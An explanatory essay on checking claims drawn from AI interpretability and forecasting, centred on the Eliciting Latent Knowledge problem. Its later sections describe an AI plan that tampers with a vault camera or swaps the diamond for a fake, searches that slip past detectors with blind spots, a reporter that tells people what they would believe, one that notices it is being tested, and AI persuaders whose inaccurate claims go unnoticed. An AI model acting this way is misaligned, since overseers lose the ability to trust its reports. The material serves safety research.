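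Reading a theorem's formal statement can take a lot of work. In a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, the statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully, and he considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. This makes sense if most mistakes in the definitions would make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

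Experiments have the same weakness as formal proofs, since both test only someone's translation of a claim into a checkable form. The translation is usually looser in a laboratory than in Lean. An experimenter has to decide which measurement stands for "the player has learned the idea" or "this part of the brain responds to food".

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. It outputs a move without a reason, so people who want the reason need a readout.

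Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and human players lack. They started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. AlphaZero probably learned the ideas behind these differences late in training.

For each position the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that its search had considered and rated lower. They assumed that AlphaZero preferred its line because of some concept, and that a direction in the network's activations represents this concept. In their notation *v* is the direction, and *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations at the same step of the chosen line and a rejected one. They looked for a *v* that gives

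*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, so that the concept is always at least as strong in the chosen line. If AlphaZero was avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Among the directions that met the conditions, they sought the one with the smallest ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the absolute sizes of its entries, which sets most entries to zero. This is a convex optimisation problem, which means that a search for the best solution cannot get stuck at one that is merely better than its neighbours.

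They first tried the method on concepts that people already know. The inequality held in 99% of the positions they had kept aside for the presence of particular pieces, and in 76% for concepts from the chess engine Stockfish.

The method also produces many useless directions, such as ones that apply to a single position or restate something familiar. To remove them, the researchers used AlphaZero to teach each concept to a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the later version in positions that illustrated the concept. The student trained on some of these positions and was tested on others. A concept counted as teachable if the student improved more after this training than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

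A further filter removed concepts that were not new to people. The researchers collected activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction better from the AlphaZero activations than from the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of 10,000 candidate concepts, about 175 would pass both filters.

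Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tested the surviving concepts by solving puzzles built from them, studying AlphaZero's solutions and taking another test. In one position, most players would capture with the rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to the back row to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* that all four grandmasters improved, though they call the study preliminary.

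The result is weak evidence that the grandmasters learned the concepts. If each player had an even chance of improving through practice and luck alone, all four would improve one time in sixteen. Practice alone probably helps, which would make that outcome more likely, and the study had no grandmasters who practised without studying the solutions. It is also hard to judge from four outstanding players whether ordinary players could learn the same ideas.

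The score also measured whether grandmasters came to choose AlphaZero's moves, so treating a higher score as improvement requires trusting that those moves are good. That trust is reasonable in chess, because AlphaZero's games show its strength. A medical model with an equally persuasive teaching method could teach doctors its mistakes, and their agreement with the model would rise in the same way.

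The readout could be wrong about nearly all its candidates and still be useful, because the student network tested them easily. World champions have little time, so the few concepts that reached them had to be good. The grandmasters also did part of the interpreting, since they received only examples of each concept and each had to work out the common idea. They saw no definitions, so a vague or mistaken label, which is a common fault of readouts, could not mislead them.

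### A signal for Alzheimer's disease in the blood

Prima Mente trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA, including the chemical marks on it, known as methylation. It then used the model to detect Alzheimer's disease from the DNA fragments found in everyone's blood. The classifier's training data came from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. Goodfire read the classifier's internals in two ways to find out how it worked.

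Probes showed that Pleiades accurately represented both the methylation and the length of each fragment, but they didn't show which mattered for the diagnosis. To find out, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder and used gradient attribution, which estimates how much the prediction would change if a feature changed slightly. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine tracked fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most because earlier work had linked it to the disease.

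They then tested the idea without Pleiades. They described the fragments from each of 354 regions of the genome by seven simple measures of length, such as the average, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements per person. They kept the 11 measurements that proved useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamples of the 81 people, and combined these into a score using logistic regression, a simple statistical model. The researchers applied the score to 25 people from a different study, and did the same for methylation and for estimates of which cell types the DNA came from.

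They report the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every patient above every healthy person has an AUROC of 1.

| Signals that the simple model used | AUROC in the 25 new people | 95% interval |
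|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length did better than chance, though the lower end of its interval is close to 0.5. The intervals for fragment length and methylation overlap too much to tell from 25 people which signal is better. For example, if 12 of the 25 had the disease, the AUROC would be computed from 156 pairs of one patient and one healthy person. Each patient would appear in 13 of those pairs, so one unusual patient could move the result by up to 0.08.

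The comparison tested the claim about the blood, since the simple model measures fragment length directly. If Goodfire had misread Pleiades, or if the link had been a fluke among the first 81 people, the score would probably have done no better than chance in the new group.

An artefact is harder to rule out. The new group differed from the first in age, method of diagnosis and perhaps sample handling, so an accident of one laboratory's procedures would probably not have carried over. The researchers replaced the measurements with their ranks within each person to reduce such effects further. But if patients in both studies differ from healthy volunteers in some other way, such as the medicines they take, fragment length could reflect that difference instead of the disease. The score did not detect Parkinson's disease (AUROC 0.51), which is evidence against an effect of brain disease or poor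 health in general, but not against a confounder specific to Alzheimer's patients.

Goodfire leaves this possibility open, since establishing a mechanism would take experiments, and says validation in larger groups is under way. The study shows, as Goodfire claims, that fragment length is worth validating. Goodfire presents interpretability as a way to choose which hypotheses to test first. A doctor who used the score to diagnose patients today would be relying on a claim that has passed one weak check.

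### Explanations tested in a brain scanner

Neuroscientists can predict how a person's brain responds to a story by feeding the same story to a language model and relating its internal representations to brain scans. The predictions are good, but they do not show what a given part of the brain responds to. Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* describes a method, generative causal testing, that turns such a model into short explanations, then tests them.

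The method first finds the phrases for which a model of one small patch of the brain predicts the strongest response. A language model then summarises these phrases in a few words, such as "food preparation". The summary describes the patch model's predictions, whereas a probe or a sparse autoencoder would work on its activations. The explanation can be wrong if the patch model is inaccurate or if the summary misses what the phrases have in common.

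A language model then writes new stories with paragraphs designed to match the explanation. Three people who had been scanned earlier returned to read them. The explanation passed if the patch responded significantly more to these paragraphs than to ordinary text. This is an experiment because the researchers chose what the people read, whereas Goodfire could only observe a difference between two groups. The stories generally activated the intended regions in all three people.

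A pass shows that text of this kind activates the region, but not that the explanation is the best one. For example, the researchers studied three neighbouring regions that respond to places. At first, the stories for one region also activated the other two, so "places" described all three without distinguishing them. The researchers then made the test stricter by writing stories that should activate one region without activating its neighbours. One region turned out to respond more to the names of places, such as Tokyo, than to location in general, which narrowed the claim about it.

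The same difficulty affects any explanation in words. Stories about preparing food also mention kitchens, families and smells, and a region that responds to one of these would pass the test for food preparation. To tell a response to kitchens from a response to cooking, researchers would need stories about kitchens in which nobody cooks. The number of such alternatives has no obvious limit, and the experiment excludes only the ones researchers think of and test.

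The study then found small areas in the front of the brain that respond to dialogue, clock times and measurements. Nobody had been looking for these areas. It also recovered known results, such as regions that respond to places, so the method's explanations could be compared with established answers. Explanations were more trustworthy where the underlying model of the brain was more stable, so users can estimate in advance which ones are likely to pass a test. The tests used new stories but not new people, so they don't show whether the same small areas exist in other brains.

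### Readouts and other sources of ideas

Passing a check does not show that a readout was the best way to find the claim. A laboratory with a fixed budget for experiments should take its ideas from whichever source is right most often, after allowing for cost. In the Alzheimer's study's small comparison, an idea from the readout did better than two from earlier research. But cancer researchers were already using fragment length to detect tumours, so a scientist could have thought to try it for Alzheimer's without looking inside a model.

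Chess players, too, had learned from AlphaZero before anyone extracted concepts from it. By studying its games, they noticed, for instance, that it often advances the pawns at the edges of the board. Schut and colleagues argue that players see the games through the ideas they already have, and so tend to miss what is new. Their novelty filter addresses this, but a direct test would give some grandmasters the extracted concepts and others equal time with AlphaZero's games.

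When a model can answer questions, asking it is usually easier than reading its internals, and a conclusive check makes the two methods equally safe. Finding the Jacobian counterexample and the origin of the seeds didn't require a probe. AlphaZero and Pleiades don't communicate in language, so researchers can't ask them for their reasons. Readouts are most useful for models like these, as long as researchers have the resources to test the results.

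A fair measure of a readout would be the share of all its suggestions that passed, including unpublished ones. Published successes do not provide this number, because researchers seldom publish a feature that led nowhere. The chess study is unusual in reporting how many candidates its filters removed.

Checks also don't reveal what a readout omits. If Pleiades relies on another signal that the nine features do not capture, no experiment on fragment length will reveal it. When the readout is used to generate hypotheses, the omission means a missed discovery, which someone may make later by other means. It is more serious when people read a model to learn whether a plan has a dangerous side effect, because they may go ahead with the plan if the readout shows no danger.

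## Which claims cannot be tested before acting on them?

Two kinds of claim cannot be tested before people act on them. The first is a claim about an action's effects decades from now, such as how a pension reform will affect poverty in 2056. The second is a claim that a plan is safe, which people can fully test only by carrying out the plan. By contrast, researchers could test whether short DNA fragments accompany Alzheimer's disease without treating any patient based on that claim.

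### Consequences that arrive too late

The answer to the pension question will not be known until 2056, but the government has to decide now. Weather forecasters can use past forecasts to judge how far to trust new ones. A government has less to learn from because it reforms pensions rarely, and each time in a different economy.

Even after the outcome is known, it reveals little about how accurate the forecast was. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, point out that nobody will ever know whether the yearly risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, there would still be a 28% chance of 25 years without nuclear war, so a forecaster who correctly gave a 72% chance of war would look badly wrong more than a quarter of the time.

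The government also wants to know what difference the reform will make. That depends on how much poverty there would have been without it, which nobody can observe. The economist David Rhys Bernard distinguishes forecasts of what the world will look like from forecasts of what an action will change, and argues that researchers have mostly studied the first type. In a randomised trial, the people who do not receive the treatment show roughly what would have happened without it. Bernard used this comparison in *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a project on the funding site Manifund. Seven trials had published early results, typically from two years after they began, and were about to produce results from five to ten years after. Forecasters who had seen only the early results predicted the later ones.

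Experienced forecasters and academics both did better than members of the public. The experienced forecasters gave more realistic ranges than the academics but were no better at naming the most likely effect. All three groups were overconfident. *Forecasting Social Science*, which covers 66 projects with known results, gives more encouraging evidence about forecasting the effects of actions. Forecasters tended to overestimate effects, but their average forecast was a good guide to the actual effect. Neither source of evidence extends to the pension reform, because no government will run a thirty-year trial that randomly assigns countries to pension systems.

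### How accurate are forecasts over decades?

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge, such as a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which gave no standard of reliability. Few forecasters had stated a probability, so being right half the time could be a good record or a terrible one, depending on whether they were 50% or 90% confident. There was usually no simple rule to compare the forecasts with, and often no sign that anyone had planned to check the results. Ideally, Muehlhauser would like to see a series of new experiments on many long-range forecasts, but each would take at least ten years to give a result.

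Tetlock had started work like this in 1988, as a sideline to a larger project. Thirteen forecasters gave the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters answered similar questions and also gave the probability that various national borders would change. The 25-year forecasts from 1997 came due in 2022.

Tetlock and colleagues scored each forecast with the Brier score, (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table compares specialists in each subject with the other forecasters and with a rule that gives every case the same probability, equal to how often such events happened. This rule has an unfair advantage, because nobody could have known that frequency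 beforehand.

| | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: rule | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5 years** | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| **10 years** | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| **25 years** | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave the declarations that happened an average probability of 72%, and those that did not 9%. The border specialists did no better than other forecasters and gave the border changes that happened an average probability of only 37%. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that scientists understand the requirements for building a bomb much better than the causes of secession.

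Some long-range forecasting is possible, but the evidence is thin. The researchers chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a better chance. The nuclear result depends on three events, the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and the North Korean test of 2006. The statistical comparison treats 126 combinations of country and horizon as separate cases, although the same three countries account for every declaration.

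The accuracy was also well below the 99% that an unchecked source needed in the earlier example with the larger loss. The nuclear specialists were on the correct side of 50% in 96% of cases, but someone who always answered "no" would have been right about 92% of the time. When the border specialists put the chance of a change below 50%, the change still happened in 9% of cases.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, some subject experts and others "superforecasters" with excellent records in earlier tournaments, about threats to humanity. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172 questions to be settled. Individual participants did not beat a rule that extended the current trend. They were especially wrong about AI. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International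 Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did.

In this tournament, accuracy on the 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks, so identifying the most accurate forecasters would not have shown which long-term views to trust. Tetlock's study found a similar pattern for nuclear war. The nuclear specialists had been more accurate over 10 and 25 years, but they put the probability of nuclear war within a century at 40%, almost the same as everyone else's 42%.

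Simple statistical models forecast some quantities better. According to *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, basic models of economic data are reasonably well calibrated 10 and 25 years ahead, meaning outcomes fall inside the predicted ranges about as often as the models predict. A calibrated range can still be too wide to help a government choose between two policies, and it does not show what either policy would change.

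An AI model may forecast far better than any of these people, but its users could not establish this from a few decades of history. A short-term proxy, such as savings in the first five years after a pension reform, helps only if people know how well it predicts the outcome they care about.

### The diamond in the vault

A plan can interfere with the evidence, which is a bigger problem than the delay. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains this with a story about a diamond kept in a building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery, so an AI system operates it.

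The system works as follows:

1. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow.
2. People rate samples of predicted footage by how good the outcome looks, and a second model learns to predict their ratings.
3. A search goes through many sequences of actions, and the system carries out the one whose predicted footage gets the best rating.

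People can follow some of the sequences, such as one that just closes a door. Many others are much too complicated to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage.

Suppose a thief breaks in to steal a diamond monitored by a camera. One sequence of actions traps the thief and keeps the diamond in place. Another lets the thief take the diamond but puts a fake in its place. A third also loses the diamond but tampers with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. The predicted footage is the same for all three, so they get the same excellent rating.

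The predictor is right about the footage each time and the search selects for high ratings, so none of this requires a malfunction or an intention to deceive. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, since otherwise it could not have predicted the footage once the camera stopped showing the room. This is latent knowledge, and a readout that recovered it would let the owner reject the plan. But they worry that a reporter trained to answer questions about the diamond might learn to give the answer a person watching the footage would give.

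Installing more sensors, such as a second camera pointed at the first and a scale under the pedestal, would rule out some bad plans. The scale would detect a crude glass copy of the wrong weight, but not a fake of the right weight. The search selects for plans that satisfy every sensor at once.

Adding sensors can still help. If fooling all of them is harder than stopping the thief, the search will probably find a plan that protects the diamond before it finds one that fools the sensors. Christiano and colleagues accept that independent sensors are a sensible precaution, but they warn that the approach may fail once a system can carry out sufficiently sophisticated plans, and that nobody can be sure in advance when that will be. They also think it is dangerous to depend on an ever-growing set of sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

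People could instead refuse to use systems that choose plans nobody understands, but Christiano and colleagues expect that somebody will have strong reasons to build such systems if they work very well.

The owner cannot test the plan by carrying it out and watching what happens, because a bad plan would lose the diamond. The footage would also look the same whether the plan had worked or failed, so the owner could learn the truth only from evidence the plan had not affected, perhaps by having a jeweller examine the stone.

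An owner could rehearse a plan for guarding a vault with a worthless stone inside. This would catch some bad plans and might be enough for a vault, but it tests only the break-ins the owner thinks to stage. A plan that affects a whole country's power supply or population can't be rehearsed at full scale.

### How a search finds the detector's mistakes

Suppose the owner has a detector, perhaps a probe on the predictor's activations, that recognises 95% of harmful plans. That sounds good, and for one harmful plan chosen at random it would be. But the search may turn up many harmful plans that look good. If there are *k* of them, and the detector misses each with probability *m*, the chance that at least one gets past it is

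1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ

| Chance of missing each harmful plan | 10 harmful plans | 100 harmful plans | 1,000 harmful plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

If a detector misses 5% of harmful plans and there are 100 of them, at least one is almost certain to get through. To keep the chance of any getting through below 1% with 1,000 harmful plans, the detector must miss no more than about 1 in 100,000.

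The same formula helps someone who uses a readout to generate hypotheses, because they need only one success, while the owner of the vault needs to avoid every failure. If 5% of a source's claims are true, a hundred claims will almost certainly include a true one, and the checks can pick it out.

The system will not necessarily carry out a harmful plan that gets past the detector. If there are 100 harmful plans, the detector misses 5% of them, and 95 safe plans also look good and pass, then about five harmful plans get through. A system choosing at random among the plans that pass would carry out a harmful one about 5% of the time. The danger is much greater if harmful plans get higher ratings, which could easily happen, since tampered footage can show a spotless vault while a real struggle with a thief leaves broken glass. If harmful plans always get higher ratings than safe ones, the system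 carries one out whenever at least one passes, which happens 99.4% of the time.

It is also hard to show that a detector is good enough. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100,000 harmful plans, a tester would have to run it on about 300,000 harmful plans without a miss. The test plans would also have to resemble the ones the search will find, and nobody knows beforehand what those look like.

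The formula assumes that the detector's misses are independent from one harmful plan to the next. Real detectors are more likely to have blind spots. One trained on examples of camera tampering might catch nearly all tampering but miss every plan that swaps the diamond for a fake. Its average miss rate could still be about 5% if swaps made up 5% of the test cases.

The effect of a blind spot depends on how varied the harmful plans are. If all 100 are of one kind, and there is a 5% chance that the detector is blind to that kind, then there is a 5% chance that all 100 get through and otherwise none do. That is far below the 99.4% chance of at least one getting through if misses were independent. But if the plans are of many kinds and the search is bound to reach the kind that the detector misses, at least one is certain to get through. The average miss rate is 5% in both cases, so the owner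 can't use it to determine which case applies.

Shared blind spots also limit how much extra detectors can help. If four detectors each missed 5% of harmful plans independently, all four would miss the same plan about 6 times in a million, which is good enough even for 1,000 harmful plans. If they had all learned from the same examples and shared a blind spot covering 1 in 1,000 harmful plans, the combined miss rate would be at least 0.1%, however many such detectors the owner added. By the table, the chance that at least one of 1,000 harmful plans gets through would then be at least 63%.

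### Judging the argument instead

When a claim cannot be tested, people can still judge whether the reasons for it are convincing. Microscope AI also leaves the decisions to people.

Argument does not always bring informed people closer to agreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament spent four months discussing their forecasts, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more worried, especially about AI, and neither side changed the other's views much. Groups that give very different probabilities for the same event cannot both be well calibrated, but the discussion did not establish which group was wrong.

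People can also change their minds too easily. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically took 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a person.

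Compared with a neutral chat, the AI systems moved people by about 13 points. Competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, although they had helped choose the topics, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Professional fundraisers moved them by 6.9 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence.

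The AI systems seem to have won by making many factual claims, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers forced them to write short messages at a debater's speed, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. Across the experimental conditions, the number of claims predicted how much people changed their views better than the number of accurate claims did.

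People who had heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied or made things up (the correlation was 0.05). People's sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. In the earlier formula, *s* was about equal to *f* for these judges, so a pass from them was almost no evidence that a claim was true.

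Human review can still be useful despite this result. The study's participants were members of the public giving opinions on policy, with no time to look anything up and nothing to lose by being wrong. An engineer with weeks to examine a plan and its data, and a colleague paid to find flaws, is in a much better position. The AI systems in the study were also instructed to persuade, while a probe or sparse autoencoder has no such instructions.

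That last difference would shrink if developers trained a system to produce explanations that people approve of, because such training rewards whatever convinces people, true or not, just as the search in the vault selects for footage that looks good. If an AI system can write a thousand arguments for the safety of a plan and people see only the most convincing one, the selection calculation also applies to the reviewers, and the argument they see is likely to exploit whatever they tend to overlook.

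Delaying a decision and limiting an AI system's output both look like easy safeguards. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so people might judge more calmly if they wait. The follow-up does not show how long a wait would be enough, and people who lose conviction have not necessarily noticed an error, since they forget true arguments too. Limiting the length and speed of what an AI system writes removed its advantage over the debaters, but there is no sign that it helped people to recognise false claims.

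## What would a guarantee as strong as ELK have to deliver?

The owner of a vault cannot tell from camera footage whether a plan protects the diamond or only fakes the picture, and may not be able to judge arguments about the plan either. The predictor's internal state probably contains the answer, so Christiano and colleagues propose training a reporter, a component that reads this state and answers people's questions. To solve ELK, developers would need a way to train a reporter that truthfully conveys the information in the predictor's internal state, even on questions where nobody would notice a false answer.

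### Two reporters with the same record

The obvious method has five steps:

1. Developers train the predictor to forecast camera footage.
2. They attach a reporter that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language.
3. They collect situations in which people are sure what happened, for example because a weak AI system ran the vault and any tampering was clumsy.
4. They train the reporter until its answers in these situations match people's answers.
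5. They ask it about plans that nobody understands, and hope that it will be as accurate there.

To show how the last step could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and people both reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables with probabilities linking them. The predictor's variables might record what occupies each point in the room. A person has one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the thief's bag". Training could then produce either of two reporters:

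- The **direct translator** finds the diamond's position in the predictor's variables and converts it into the person's terms.
- The **human simulator** uses only the planned actions and the predicted footage. It works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer | Can people label the case correctly? |
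|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | It is there | It is there | Yes |
| A thief takes it and leaves an empty pedestal on camera | It is gone | It is gone | Yes |
| A thief takes it and tapes a crooked photograph over the lens | It is gone | It is gone | Yes |
| The system swaps it for a fake that no person could detect | It is gone | It is there | No |

The two reporters disagree only in the last case, which developers can't include in the training data because they don't know the right answer. Both reporters would answer every training question correctly, so by Bayes' rule each correct answer leaves the odds between them unchanged. A developer who starts out thinking that the human simulator and the direct translator are equally likely should still think so after ten million correct answers. Correct answers do rule out reporters that misunderstand the questions or answer carelessly,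 so a good training record is evidence of competence.

The problem also affects language models. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives the example of a model that says breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Its developers train it by marking superstitious answers wrong and sensible ones right. This could teach the model to tell the truth, or to say whatever the person asking believes is true.

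Mistakes in the training data can also favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If people mislabel 10 of 10,000 training cases in ways that the human simulator can predict, the direct translator appears to make ten errors and the human simulator none. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising only answers that people are confident are wrong, and training another AI system to point out how a label could be mistaken, so that people can discard doubtful cases.

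### Evidence beyond the answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version of this argument. They represent the training environment as a causal diagram that includes the model's answers and the evaluator who rewards them. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the model can learn their pattern, every fully capable model will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator. For example, an engineer might correctly label thousands of simple programs as sound or faulty. A model trained on those labels could learn to predict either whether code is correct or whether the engineer would think so. The two predictions would differ only on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

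The second result covers only training methods that have no preference among models that perform equally well in training. Real methods tend towards some solutions over others, so the result doesn't show how often training goes wrong. Developers who want a guarantee therefore need a method that favours the direct translator for some reason other than its answers. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that supervisors with limited resources who see only a model's text cannot distinguish a model that is honest about what it knows from one that makes things up plausibly.

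One possible reason is simplicity. To answer a question about the diamond, the direct translator needs only a rule for finding diamonds in the predictor's variables, while the human simulator needs a model of all human reasoning on the subject. Developers could therefore penalise complicated reporters. But the rule gets longer as the predictor's model of the world becomes less like ours. If the predictor tracks atoms, even counting the people in a room takes a long translation, while the human simulator stays the same size. With a large enough predictor, the penalty would favour the human simulator.

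Another idea is for developers to replace the predictor with one that represents the world differently. The direct translator should then fail, while the human simulator should keep answering, because it needs only the footage. Astral Codex Ten compares this to secretly giving a Chinese translator a recording in Japanese, which an honest translator couldn't translate but a fraud would "translate" as fluently as before. However, a bad reporter could pass this test by checking whether it is attached to the original predictor and giving nonsense answers if it isn't.

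Developers could also reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that would defeat this. It uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the footage, so its answers vary with the state but have nothing to do with the diamond.

A more targeted test would change only the part of the state that represents the diamond's location and see whether the answer changes to match. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes such an experiment, in which researchers trained a model to make choices according to the different preferences of 100 characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing between washing machines. They then intervened on the model's internals and found evidence that its reports about these preferences had the same localised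 cause as the knowledge they described. The researchers knew what the model had learned because they had chosen the preferences. The owner of the vault would first have to find out which part of the state represents the diamond, which is most of the problem.

### What counts as a failure

Christiano and colleagues count an answer as a failure of ELK only if it meets three conditions:

1. **The model understands the question.** It is enough that the model can predict how people would answer almost any question about the terms involved, including hypothetical ones.
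2. **The answer is unambiguously wrong.** The question has to be about something concrete, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and the case must not be a borderline one.
3. **The model knows that the answer is wrong.** The clearest sign is that the model correctly predicts the effects of an event while its reporter denies that the event happened.

The fake diamond example meets all three conditions. The predictor forecasts footage of a diamond because it has predicted the swap, and it can use words such as "diamond" and "still in the room" as people do. If somebody replaces a chair splinter by splinter, people can disagree about whether it is still the same chair, but a reporter that answers that nothing has happened to the chair has clearly failed.

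The third condition is the hardest to make precise. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge, but one informal sign they give is that the model's computation contains a feature that reliably tracks the fact and improves the model's predictions. A successful probe shows that a feature tracks the fact, but not that the model uses that feature.

Friedl and colleagues define honesty formally instead. An answer is honest if it is the value the model considers most probable, given everything it observes:

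Pr(*Y* = answer | what the model observes) ≥ Pr(*Y* = any other value | what the model observes)

Their example is a model that reads temperature, rainfall and wind from weather reports and has to say whether the sun was shining. If it thinks sunshine was 60% likely, "sunny" is an honest answer even if the day was overcast, but a truthful answer has to match the actual weather. They prove that honest and truthful answers are the same for a model that has enough information and is capable enough to use it.

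This definition would not be enough for the vault. A model that gives the diamond a 51% chance of being safe and one that gives it a 99.999% chance would both honestly answer "safe". An owner who could lose a lot also needs to know the probability.

### Narrow elicitation

The three conditions limit the problem to questions that people already understand and could answer without hesitation if they knew what had happened. Christiano and colleagues call this narrow elicitation. Suppose somebody asks Bob for the capital of France, and he says "Paris". People assume that he learned this at some point and is recalling it. If a tiny machine in his brain had produced the word instead, a reporter that attributed it to his schooling would have failed. If somebody had asked Bob for a random number and a machine had influenced his choice, the reporter could acceptably answer "chance", because people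 have no detailed explanation for such choices that the machine could contradict.

Christiano and colleagues think that narrow answers may be enough to use powerful AI safely. People could ask whether a plan leaves them alive, fed and free over the next day, rather than whether it leads to a good world in a hundred years. They could leave harder judgements to their future selves, who would do the same in turn. These questions rarely involve borderline cases, and if it has become unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

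This version of ELK leaves out at least three things.

Some manipulation is too subtle for narrow questions to reveal. Suppose a brilliant marketer picks a ten-second advertisement so that a viewer will decide, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips, and nothing in the viewer's life looks wrong at any point. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing the viewer with versions of that person who saw other, equally acceptable advertisements. Almost none of them would want to make paperclips, so a system could treat the viewer's decision as suspect without knowing how the manipulation works. But unusual outcomes are not always bad. If most mixtures of air slowly damaged people's judgement, the few people breathing normal air would look like the exception. Christiano and colleagues regard this idea as tentative.

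Narrow elicitation does not require a model to teach people concepts they lack. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of a model that knows about viruses and answers questions from people who believe that bad air, or miasma, causes influenza. If ten guests fell ill after a party, the model could reasonably answer that there was miasma, since people use that word for whatever makes guests fall ill together. It would not have to explain viruses, so its users would not learn that they should wash their hands. This seriously limits the use of microscope AI for science, where new concepts are often the most valuable finds. The chess researchers faced this problem with AlphaZero, and they gave grandmasters examples instead of answers.

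A solution to ELK removes errors in the readout but not the model's own mistakes, so a claim becomes exactly as reliable as the model. If the blood model has mistaken a freezing delay for a sign of disease, an honest reporter will pass that mistake on. How much a solution helps differs between the two kinds of untestable claim. For the vault, accurate predictions of the footage are evidence that the predictor knows what happened to the diamond. For the effect of a pension reform in 2056, an honest reporter would reveal the model's real forecast, but nobody would know whether the forecast was any good.

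### Why demand success in the worst case?

Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, however unlikely. They fear that a method that works for AI of roughly human ability could stop working soon after AI passes that level, without clear warning and too late for anybody to develop another. They think this standard speeds up research, because testing a method against imagined cases takes far less time than running an experiment. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that ELK can be solved to this standard at about 50%.

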